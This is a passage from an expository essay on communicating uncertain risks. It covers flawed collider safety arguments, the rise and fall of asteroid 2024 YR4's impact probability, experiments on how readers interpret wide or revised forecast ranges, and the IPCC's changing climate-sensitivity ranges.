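Ord and colleagues say that doubt about the reasoning behind a one-in-a-billion estimate should raise the estimate, not only make it less certain. The true probability could be lower, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any other value will raise the total. Doubt about an estimate close to 100% would lower it for the same reason. Estimates in the middle hardly change, and Ord and colleagues suggest that a 10% estimate might become 10.001%.

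Error rates in other work give some idea of how often arguments fail. One statistical model implies that between 0.1 and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong on about 1 to 2% of the drug charts that researchers have checked. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, estimated that the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the reported annual risk.

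The safety argument for that collider did have a flaw: it treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean more danger, even though the possibility of a flaw raises the estimate.

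The disputed term in the formula is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest to estimate. The total depends mostly on the one in a thousand they chose for it. A reader who put the probability of the catastrophe at one in a billion before reading the report would return to that figure on finding a mistake in it, so their total would stay at about one in a billion. The formula therefore matters most when people have no good reason, apart from the argument itself, to think the danger is tiny. Ord and colleagues think this was true of the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would cause a disaster, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

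A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. Mangano's published safety analysis, written with Steven Giddings, gives three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make them easier to rule out. If they did neither, similar black holes from cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the failures may be related, as with the nuclear control rods, because the arguments share some of their physics.

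Ord and colleagues apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Unlike with the flooding river, a narrowing range of outcomes raised the probability of disaster for the asteroid that briefly threatened Earth in early 2025. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives the first estimates of an impact in December 2032 as about 0.05%. By 27 January they had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts governments. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives 1.2% for that date, three weeks before the peak of 3.1% on 18 February.

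Throughout those weeks, astronomers kept estimating where the asteroid would be on 22 December 2032. Each set of observations left a cloud of possible positions, and the impact probability was the share of the cloud that Earth covered. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) compares Earth to the bull's-eye on a paper target. When a better estimate rules out the edges of the paper, the bull's-eye takes up more of the remaining area, even if the bullet will miss.

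The cloud was long and thin, so a line is a fair simplification. Let w be the width of Earth, d the distance from the centre of the cloud to Earth, and σ the standard deviation of the possible positions along the line. If they follow a bell curve much wider than Earth, then

$$P(\text{impact})\approx\frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

As σ shrinks, the fraction grows because Earth takes up a larger share of a smaller cloud, but the exponential term shrinks because Earth is further out in the cloud's tail. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the probability peaks when σ equals d. The table uses Earth's real width of about 12,756 km and an invented distance of 100,000 km.

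| Standard deviation of the position | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 400,000 km | 1.2% |
| 200,000 km | 2.2% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

The published estimates followed a similar course, but the real cloud both shrank and moved. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe a week around the full moon in February when nobody could observe the asteroid. Afterwards, two single measurements from medium-sized telescopes raised NASA's figure to its peak. Observations from larger telescopes then moved the cloud away from Earth within days.

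The same cloud led to a second scare, about the Moon. As the cloud shrank and no longer included Earth, the Moon filled a larger share of it, and the chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in the week when the chance for Earth collapsed. By the time the asteroid faded from view that spring, the chance of a lunar impact had reached about 4%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to check this. Measured along a line with Earth at zero, the predicted position was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km, and the asteroid would hit the Moon if it arrived between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has 4.2% of its area between those two positions.

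In February 2026 astronomers found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, which moved the prediction to −280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km. The nearest edge of the strip that would mean a lunar impact is now 28 standard deviations away. If the observations had cut the standard deviation to 10,000 km without moving the prediction, the chance of a lunar impact would have risen to about 6.5%.

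On a bell curve, the chance of an error of 28 standard deviations is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The only risk worth considering is therefore a mistake in the analysis, the risk that Ord and colleagues describe. Three teams measured the asteroid's position separately with different methods and agreed closely, which makes an undetected mistake much less likely.

### Whether the rise to 3.1% was real

Richard Moissl, who runs planetary defence at the European Space Agency, said at the time that the probability had risen although nothing had truly changed, according to CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*. The asteroid's path hadn't changed, but the probability describes what people know, and the evidence on 18 February justified more concern than it had in January. If the calculations were sound, about one in 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% will hit. The record is much too short to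 check this, because in the past 25 years only this asteroid and Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004, have passed 1% at a size large enough to do serious damage.

The European Space Agency also called the rising probability "an expected result", which is only partly right. The rule that possible later estimates must average out to the present one applies here too, as the statistician Lumley (2025) points out. As time passes, more of the possible futures have an estimate of zero, so the estimates in the remaining ones must rise to compensate. Suppose that from 1.2% the figure could go only to 3.1% or to zero. Then the chance of reaching 3.1% was

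$$\frac{1.2}{3.1}\approx 39\%$$

The impact probability was more likely to fall than to rise by that much. Rises look typical partly because an asteroid whose probability falls right away never makes the news. Years earlier, *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) had described the pattern of a rise followed by a fall.

D'Abramo would instead have told the public what share of all flagged asteroids of a given size will ever hit Earth. For asteroids the size of Apophis, he puts that share at less than one in a million, while the calculated probability for Apophis reached about 1 in 38. His figure is a useful reminder that nearly all alarms are false. But it is the same for an asteroid with a calculated probability of one in a million as for one at 3%, so it leaves out what observations have shown about each asteroid.

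On 4 February, Farnocchia (2025), an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave the warning network a better description of the uncertainty. The slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, reported simulations of how the estimate might change as telescopes gathered more data. It would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could exceed 20%. These figures describe the estimate's resilience, and they fit Lumley's rule, under which an estimate of around 2% has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 20%.

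A range could have misled readers about how much was still unknown. On 18 February the three centres that calculate impact probabilities gave 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. A range of 2.3 to 3.1% would have summarised these estimates accurately, but it would also have suggested that the answer was nearly settled. Five days later the probability was almost zero.

### A test for when wider means riskier

A reader can check whether a wider range raises or lowers the risk by averaging the risk at two values, one above the centre of the range and one the same distance below. If the average is higher than the risk at the centre, and keeps rising or stays high as the two values move apart, a wider range with the same centre means more risk, and if the average is lower, it means less.

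Widening a range around the same centre can raise the average risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the river is expected to peak at 3 metres, the wall holds and there is no flood risk. If the peak is equally likely to be 0 or 6 metres, the risk is 50%, because the wall fails at 6. With an expected peak of 6 metres, a flood is certain, but equally likely peaks of 3 and 9 metres lower the risk to 50%. An annual probability that is equally likely to be 0 or 2% gives the same risk as 1% over one year, but a lower risk over a century. When a range is measured in multiples, its ends are the same factor above and below the centre. A tenfold range around 1% therefore runs from 0.1% to 10%, and those two values average about 5%.

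Showing how uncertainty affects the risk of an asteroid impact takes more than two possible positions. As two positions move apart, the average risk is zero until one of them falls on Earth, and zero again once it passes beyond. Widening a whole cloud of possible positions raises the risk only until the cloud's standard deviation equals the distance from its centre to Earth.

The test assumes that the centre hasn't moved, and a reader who has only the two ends of a range can't always tell whether it has. If "2 to 5%" and "1 to 10%" are both 90% ranges of lognormal distributions, they have the same median, 3.2%, but the average rises from 3.3% to 4.0% with the wider range. A precaution that costs 3.5 units and prevents a loss of 100 is therefore worth buying only after the change. If the publisher had kept the average at 3.3% by lowering the median to about 2.6%, the new range would have been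 roughly 0.8 to 8%, and the precaution still wouldn't be worth buying.

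## How readers interpret wide and widened ranges

Few readers will work out the average behind a range or compare it with the average behind the previous one. Most draw conclusions from the width of the range, perhaps comparing it with the width of an older one. Most experiments on these conclusions come from a group of psychologists in Norway and the UK, who mainly used outcome ranges from climate science and geology.

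### Two readings of width

A forecast that the temperature in Oslo tomorrow will be between −35 and +35°C is almost certain to be right but doesn't help a visitor pack, while a forecast of 15 to 18°C at noon is more likely to be wrong but makes the forecaster sound better informed. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) use this contrast in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* to distinguish two ways of thinking about width. People who care about accuracy see a wide range as more certain because it is more likely to contain the outcome, while those who care about informativeness see it as less certain because it suggests that the forecaster doesn't know much.

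In five experiments, 923 students and online workers from the UK, Norway and the US compared forecasts by invented teams of climate scientists. In one case, one team predicted that temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C by the end of the century, and another predicted 2.2 to 5.4°C. Some participants judged which forecast conveyed more certainty or uncertainty, and most thought the wide range conveyed more uncertainty. Others judged which forecast was more likely, or more certain, to be correct. Only about 40% of this group picked the wide range, and 25% picked the narrow one. The wide range is the better answer because it includes every value in the narrow one.

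Some people may have understood the question about which forecast was correct as a question about which team was more competent. In one experiment, participants compared the teams' trustworthiness, knowledge, models and competence on a scale from 1 (definitely the team with the wide range) to 5 (definitely the team with the narrow one). On average, they favored the team with the narrow range, whether they had just considered which forecast conveyed more certainty or uncertainty (3.5) or which was correct (3.3).

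Across both kinds of question, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained the informativeness and accuracy ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each was. The students favoured informativeness by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Those who were better with numbers didn't lean more towards accuracy.

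People who publish forecasts expect some readers to take a wide range as a sign of ignorance. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a forecaster describes flu forecasts early in the season, when there is little data and the spread is wide. The forecaster considered the spread appropriate, but some public health staff thought that publishing the forecasts would look like "an admission that they don't know what's going on".

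### Adding a probability to the range

Readers judge width differently when they know how likely the range is to contain the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 250 Americans that one geologist expected lava from a volcano to flow 25 to 35 km and that another expected 5 to 55 km. Of these, 88% thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. Another 248 people read that one geologist gave a 50% probability that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and that another gave a 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9 km. In this group, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The two flood forecasts are compatible, since a bell curve centred on 5.5 km with a standard deviation of about 2.2 km roughly fits both.

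Opinions of the narrow range also changed once people knew what had happened. The flood always extended a distance that was within the wide range but outside the narrow one. On a seven-point scale of correctness, people gave the wide forecast 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2, although a 50% range should miss half the time. So a narrow range can make a forecaster look expert beforehand and mistaken afterwards. (The researchers chose outcomes that the narrow range missed. In real life, some would have been inside it.)

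People see only whether the event happened, so the publisher of a probability range can't expect the same credit afterwards. Readers who care about accuracy have little to check, so a wide range may mainly suggest ignorance.

An earlier experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues on forecasts of a terrorist attack suggests the opposite. Hart and colleagues report that a source giving a probability range seemed about as credible to participants as one giving a single probability, and more credible when they judged the forecast in hindsight. Participants also thought a range was more useful for decisions when the probability was high, and a single figure more useful when it was low, as it usually is for catastrophes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

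Løhre and colleagues suggest giving a narrow range and a wide one together, to satisfy both kinds of reader. An agency choosing between "1 to 10%" and its middle half, "2 to 5%", could publish both. But readers would then have four numbers to take in, or six if the agency also gave each range's probability.

### When a range widens or narrows

In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) tested what people think when a forecaster replaces one range with another. Participants read two reports by an invented climate scientist, dated 2001 and 2014. Given the same final range, they trusted the scientist more if the earlier range had been wider than if it had been narrower, and were more inclined to think that scientists were getting better at predicting climate change. They also expected the next range to continue the trend.

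A second experiment changed only one end of the range. People again saw narrowing as an improvement, but they didn't trust the scientist more for it. They judged widening less harshly when the top had risen than when the bottom had fallen. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle had predicted this difference, because readers can take a higher top in a forecast of sea level rise to mean more risk rather than more uncertainty.

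This result is tentative. The difference between the two ends was statistically significant for perceived improvement (p = 0.044) but not quite for trust (p = 0.061). The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested, because they report ratings of improvement and trust but not of how large people thought the risk was. The study is a conference poster and seems to have no journal version or replication. A later journal article, *Stronger, sooner, and more certain climate change* by Løhre (2018), is about a different link, between how certain a revised forecast is and how strong an outcome it predicts. In related work, Ballard and Lewandowsky proposed that climate forecasts would be more convincing if they gave a definite amount of warming and a range of dates, but *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* reports two failed attempts to replicate their result.

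Johnson and Slovic's work on drinking water gives some support for the idea that a very low lower limit can backfire. According to Hart and colleagues, people tended to agree that a lower limit of zero, instead of one in 10 million, meant that the government could be wrong and the true risk higher. People worried slightly less when the lower limit was one in 10 million than when it was zero. The work tested a probability range, but not a revised one.

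### The trend effect

People also infer a trend when a single-number forecast is revised. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, gave 62 students in Oslo two forecasts by the same fictional climate scientist, from 2000 and 2013, and asked what the scientist would say in ten years' time.

| Forecast | 2000 | 2013 | Average guess for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75% |
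| Probability of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Most likely sea level rise | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| Most likely sea level rise | 60 cm | 40 cm | 37 cm |

Students who had read the same latest forecast expected quite different things from the next one, depending on the scientist's first forecast. Hohle and Teigen call this the trend effect. Only 16% expected no further change.

The students might have expected the trend to continue because people often revise their opinions too slowly. The researchers tested this with 243 Americans, telling some of them that the forecasts came from a computer model. In that group, 68% expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read a scientist's forecasts, so slow revision can't be the main explanation.

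In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) found that the effect persisted when people thought about reasons for the revision, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when people learned of an earlier forecast that did not fit the trend, such as 70% before a move from 60 to 70%. They also found that if an event happened, people judged a forecast that had dropped from 50 to 40% to be less accurate than one that had stayed at 40%. An agency that lowers its estimate shortly before a disaster may therefore look worse than one that had given the lower figure all along.

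The evidence that a rising estimate makes people more worried is less clear. In one of the 2015 studies, 78 students considered mountains where the landslide risk was now "moderate". Most (61%) thought people living where the risk had been low would worry most, and 28% chose those living where it had been high. But the students were guessing how other people felt. In another study, Americans imagined living in a city where the earthquake risk had risen from 20 to 35%, stayed at 40%, or fallen from 60 to 45%. Their own concern didn't differ significantly across the three cases, although most expected the rising risk to keep rising and the falling risk to keep falling.

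There is better evidence that the direction of a revision affects choices. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes ten studies by Sam Maglio and a co-author, in which events felt closer and more likely when their probability had risen to a given figure than when it had fallen to the same figure. In one study, visitors to a farmers' market could choose a free bottle of cheaper wine with no risk of contamination, or a more expensive one with a 15% chance of being corked. They were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had dropped from 20% than if it had risen from 10%.

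### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift

A good forecast has no predictable trend, because the possible later estimates must average out to the present one. If tomorrow's evidence will be one of several findings D₁, D₂ and so on, the rule for an event E is

$$P(E)=\sum_i P(D_i)\,P(E\mid D_i)$$

Today's estimate should equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible estimates. If the students were right that a move from 60% to 70% leads on average to 75%, the scientist should have said 75% already. The old figure of 60% gives readers no additional information, because the 70% already reflects what the scientist knew then.

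A forecaster who raises an estimate in small steps to avoid alarming people creates a real trend. Readers can detect it from the record, because increases tend to follow increases. One change isn't enough to show such a trend. The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for weeks and then halved in a day.

The width of a range follows a different rule. For a quantity X and new evidence D,

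$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid D)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[X\mid D]\big)$$

The left-hand side is today's variance, the square of the standard deviation. The first term on the right is the average variance after the evidence arrives, and the second measures how far the best estimate is likely to move. The second term can't be negative, so the average variance after the evidence arrives can't be higher than today's variance.

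A particular finding can still widen a range. Suppose forecasters think there is a 90% chance that an ice sheet is stable. If it is stable, they expect the sea to rise by about 0.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it is unstable, they expect 1.0 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their overall standard deviation is about 0.2 metres. Research that settles whether the ice sheet is stable will probably halve that figure, but has a 10% chance of doubling it.

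People are therefore right to expect a narrowing range to keep narrowing, at least on average, but wrong to expect a widening one to keep widening. The same is true of a second-order distribution for a probability, but not of a credal interval, which in White's painted-coin example widens whichever label comes up.

### Announcing a wider range

Suppose an agency replaces "2 to 5%" with "1 to 10%". Some readers will conclude that it knows less than before, and others will notice that the upper end has doubled and conclude that the danger has grown. If these are the lognormal ranges from earlier, the agency could say that its median hasn't moved but its average has risen from 3.3% to 4.0%, and explain what it learned that made it less sure. It could add that it has no reason to expect the next estimate to be higher.

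The agency could also publish all its past estimates, because people seem to stop seeing a trend once they know the figure has moved both ways. If it has moved only one way, the history won't help. Maglio advises marketers whose figures are falling to mention only the latest one, or to explain that the trend isn't meaningful. A public agency has to give the explanation, since journalists will find the old figure.

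Shortening the new range to "more than 1%" or "less than 10%" would be risky. Hart and colleagues describe experiments in which "more than" made people focus on the event happening and suggested that the estimate was rising, while "less than" did the opposite. People also tended to guess a probability close to the stated limit, even when "over 30%" allowed anything up to 100%. On that evidence, many readers would take "less than 10%" to mean a figure near 10% that was falling. When Hart and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019, no study had compared a phrase like "more than 30%" with the full range of 30 to 100%.

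None of these experiments showed people a probability range, widened it, and asked how large they thought the risk was. Løhre's studies used outcome ranges, and the trend studies used single figures or coloured risk levels. The earlier evidence on midpoints suggests that readers might take the midpoint of each range. A reader who did so would raise their estimate by 2 percentage points when the agency's average had risen by only 0.7, even without being alarmed or distrustful. An experiment could test this by asking separately how large people think the risk is and how much they think the agency knows, with and without a best estimate beside each range.

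## The changing range for climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the world's average surface temperature would eventually rise, over several centuries, if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and now contains about 425, roughly halfway to a doubling. The IPCC publishes an outcome range for climate sensitivity and has both widened and narrowed it, so readers have had to decide what a change in width meant.

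Extra carbon dioxide traps heat, and the planet warms until it sends enough additional heat to space to restore the balance. Suppose doubling carbon dioxide traps 4 extra watts per square metre, and each degree of warming sends another 1.3 to space. The sensitivity is then 4 divided by 1.3, or about 3.1°C. If the 1.3 could be wrong by 0.4 either way, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4°C. The range extends further above 3.1°C than below it because the result grows faster as the divisor shrinks. Most of the uncertainty comes from clouds, which can trap heat or reflect sunlight.

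### Four decades of ranges

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. According to *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026), the panel had only two early climate models. The IPCC adopted the range in 1990, kept it until 2007, and has changed it in each of its three reports since then. On the IPCC's scale, a "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

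| IPCC report | Likely range | Best estimate | Values further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | about 3°C | Under 10% chance of less than 1.5°C; values well above 4.5°C possible |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | Under 5% chance of less than 1°C; under 10% chance of more than 6°C |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | At most a 10% chance of a value outside 2–5°C |

In its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013), the IPCC said its range was wider than in 2007 because of better understanding, a longer temperature record for the air and oceans, and new estimates of how strongly gases and particles affect the planet's heat balance. It added in a footnote that it could give no best estimate because of "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence".

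### How commentators read the 2013 range

The bottom of the range had fallen while the top stayed the same. On the day the summary came out, Warren Pearce, who had been researching online climate scepticism, called this "a small degree of good news". His post, *Just one number* (2013), also describes how sceptics reacted to the missing best estimate. Marcel Crok assumed the best estimate would have fallen along with the bottom of the range, and accused the IPCC of hiding good news. Andrew Montford called the omission "disreputable".

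Pearce wondered whether the IPCC should ever have published a best estimate, since a single number lets politicians leave their own decisions to the experts. He recalled that the Danish prime minister had asked scientists before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference for "fixed targets and certain figures". A reader replied that anyone calculating the effects of a policy needs to know how likely the values in the range are, which a range alone doesn't show.

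### Why the wider range might be bad news

In *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, the economists Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) asked when lowering the bottom of the range could leave society worse off. They fitted one probability distribution to the IPCC's 2007 wording and another to its 2013 wording, taking "likely" to mean exactly 66%.

| Sensitivity | Probability, 2007 version | Probability, 2013 version |
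|---|---|---|
| 0.90°C | | 4% |
| 1.40°C | 7% | 13% |
| 1.75°C | 10% | 10% |
| 3.00°C | 66% | |
| 3.32°C | | 56% |
| 4.75°C | 13% | 13% |
| 6.25°C | 4% | 4% |
| **Average** | **3.12°C** | **3.12°C** |

To get from the first version to the second, they took the 66% at 3°C and moved 4 points of it down to 0.9°C and 6 points down to 1.4°C. On its own, this would lower the average. To keep the average at 3.12°C, they moved the remaining 56 points up by

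$$\frac{4\times 2.1+6\times 1.6}{56}\approx 0.32\text{°C}$$

The result is a mean-preserving spread. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is 17% in both versions, so the argument doesn't rely on a greater risk of extreme warming. A very mild outcome has become more likely, and the most probable outcome slightly worse.

One reason to prefer the first version is that damages are convex, meaning each further degree of warming does more harm than the one before. If harm rises with the square of the warming, going from 3 to 4°C adds 7 units and going from 3 to 2°C removes only 5. An equal chance of 2 or 4°C therefore does more harm on average than a certain 3°C.

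Risk aversion has the same effect, even if every degree does equal harm, because losing money hurts more when people are poorer. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which treats a 10% loss as equally bad for rich and poor. With these preferences, a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 20% of one's income is as bad as losing 10.6% for certain. Freeman and colleagues prove that any mean-preserving spread makes people willing to pay more to avoid warming if damages are convex or people are risk averse, provided that damages aren't concave, people aren't risk seeking, and warming is unrelated to economic growth.

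They also work through a case with both features. Warming of T degrees leaves people with a fraction of their income equal to

$$e^{-\beta T^2},\qquad \beta=0.006585$$

so 3°C costs about 6% of income and 6°C costs about 21%. With logarithmic utility, the expected harm depends only on the average of T², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

$$\mathbb E[T^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2$$

For the 2007 version this is 10.88, and for the 2013 version it is 11.27. If the future counts as much as the present, people should give up 6.9% of their income to avoid all warming under the 2007 version and 7.2% under the 2013 version. The wider range raises the share of income they should give up by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

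Freeman and colleagues thought that dropping the best estimate might be bad news too, because they took it to mean that the distribution had a lower, flatter peak. Keeping the likely range at 1.5 to 4.5°C, they calculated that a flatter distribution raises the amount worth paying. But the IPCC explained in a footnote that it dropped the estimate because its lines of evidence disagreed. Combining estimates that disagree could well flatten the peak, and it could also move the centre.

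### Whether the average had fallen

The calculation holds the average fixed, although the IPCC never said that it had stayed the same, and the new evidence may have lowered it. Freeman and colleagues allow for a small fall. The first row of the table shows their 2007 version, and the other rows show the 2013 version with different values for its main outcome, which has a 56% probability.

| Main outcome | Average sensitivity | Average of T² | Share of income worth giving up |
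|---|---|---|---|
| *2007 version* | *3.12°C* | *10.88* | *6.9%* |
| 3.32°C | 3.12°C | 11.27 | 7.2% |
| 3.25°C | 3.08°C | 11.00 | 7.0% |
| 3.22°C | 3.06°C | 10.88 | 6.9% |
| 3.00°C | 2.94°C | 10.13 | 6.5% |

The wider range is bad news unless the average sensitivity falls by more than 0.06°C. If the most probable sensitivity is still 3°C, as in 2007, people should pay less than before. So the wider range is bad news only if the 2013 evidence raised the most probable sensitivity by more than 0.2°C while lowering the bottom of the range by 0.5°C.

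That is hard to reconcile with what had changed. One reply under Pearce's post explained that studies of past climates and complex climate models still agreed on 2 to 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. The lower figures came from a few studies that fitted simpler models to recent temperature records. Adding lower estimates to an unchanged set lowers the average. However, one chapter of the full 2013 report mentions a mean of 3.2°C, though the IPCC left it out of its summaries. Freeman and colleagues openly assume that the new information adds to what scientists knew and doesn't merely correct it. I think it was more natural in 2013 to read the change as good news, though the gain was smaller than the half-degree drop in the lower end of the range suggests.

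The Institute for Energy Research, a US think tank that opposes carbon taxes, found no mathematical mistake in the paper. It correctly objected that the IPCC's statements were too vague to imply bad news without the economists' own choice of numbers. It also asked whether "Ivy League economists" would have argued for weaker policy if the bottom of the range had gone up instead. Their model does allow for that argument. When the IPCC raised the bottom from 1.5 to 2°C in 2007, the same reasoning made this good news if the average stayed the same. That doesn't show whether anyone would have written a paper about it.

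Other assumptions matter less here but could reverse the result elsewhere. If economic growth and warming tend to rise together, the hottest futures are also the richest. When Freeman and colleagues simulated strongly risk-averse people and a correlation between growth and warming above about 0.4, uncertainty about warming no longer strengthened the case for acting now. They also found artificial examples in which a distribution with a larger variance is less harmful because it is less sharply peaked. They assume exact probabilities, whereas a planner who followed the worst-case rule and looked only at the top of the likely range would have seen no change in 2013, because the top stayed at 4.5°C.

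### The range narrows again

The range did not narrow for decades, which the climate scientist Andrew Dessler thought "masked a real tremendous improvement in our understanding", as quoted in Scientific American's *Worst- and Best-Case Scenarios for Warming Less Likely, Groundbreaking Study Finds*. The article was about a 2020 assessment that informed the IPCC's 2021 range. The assessment's researchers explained on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, that they could formally combine the different lines of evidence because they had worked out how these relate to each other. They put the likely range at 2.6 to 4.1°C, with less than a 5% chance of a value below 2°C and a 6 to 18% chance of one above 4.5°C.

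Combining evidence can narrow a range a lot. If three independent methods each give 3°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, together they give 3°C with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\approx 0.58\text{°C}$$

If the three methods share an error, the true uncertainty is larger than their combined estimate suggests. But if a scientist instead reports the full spread of all three, the additional methods do nothing to narrow the range.

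In 2013, the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity to 1.5°C, which was good news. Its 2021 report raised the bottom to 2.5°C and lowered the top from 4.5°C to 4°C. The IPCC now considers 1.5°C to be outside even its wider range of 2 to 5°C.

Whether this narrowing was good news depends on how a reader had interpreted the 2013 range. Suppose the probabilities are 5% for 1.8°C, 12% for 2.25°C, 66% for 3°C, 12% for 4.5°C and 5% for 5.5°C, which fits the 2021 wording. The average is 3.16°C, and the average of T² is 10.65. Under the economists' interpretation of the 2013 range, the average of T² was 11.27, so a reader who accepted it should have been slightly relieved in 2021, although the average sensitivity had gone up. A reader who thought the main outcome had stayed at 3°C in 2013 had a figure of 10.13 and should have been more worried.

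### Proposals since 2025

Researchers writing in August 2026 still cited 2.5 to 4°C as the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, but several recent studies suggest changing one end of that range or the other. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared climate models with satellite measurements of the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. That gap grew between 2001 and 2023, and models with a low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend. When CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute, announced the study, it warned that future warming "will likely be worse than thought" unless society acts. A later paper, *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (2026), found that models with moderate sensitivity best match the size of the gap, which is evidence against the low end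 but does not support a very high sensitivity.

*Paleoclimate Pattern Effects in the Pliocene and Last Glacial Maximum* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) would lower the top of the range for climate sensitivity. Scientists estimate sensitivity partly from warm and cold periods in the distant past. In those periods, factors such as different ice sheets changed where the oceans warmed or cooled, and clouds then amplified the temperature change more than they would today. After correcting for this, Cooper and colleagues get a median of 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. Sun (2026), in *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS*, used a statistical model of the long-run link between temperature and the planet's heat balance and estimated only 2.12 to 2.49°C. The climate scientist James Hansen's team has proposed 4.8°C,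 plus or minus 1.2°C. No value falls within all three ranges, so at least one is too narrow or in the wrong place.

The blogger justdean argues in *Climate Sensitivity* that the final estimate of sensitivity makes almost no difference to what people should do. That seems right about whether to cut emissions, but how fast to cut them and how much to spend do depend on the estimate. Some people still argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* (2026) that "climate uncertainty is not our friend". He expects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, but thinks it could reach 4°C if sensitivity and the release of carbon from land and oceans both turn out to be high.

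### What negotiators did with a range

A change in a published range affects policy only if policymakers use the range. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested whether they do by interviewing 217 participants from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Over half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

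1. Each person gave probabilities for four levels of warming by 2100 (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C), assuming that countries kept their existing pledges. The median probability for staying below 2°C was 8%, at a conference that agreed to aim for "well below" it.
2. The researchers then described one path for emissions and showed the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. Everyone saw a box containing the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. One group saw only this, a second also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third saw a dot for every model.
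3. Each person gave the four probabilities again, this time for that path.

About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% kept their first answer. On average, people's second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecast. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may be reluctant to depart from their country's position, even in an interview.

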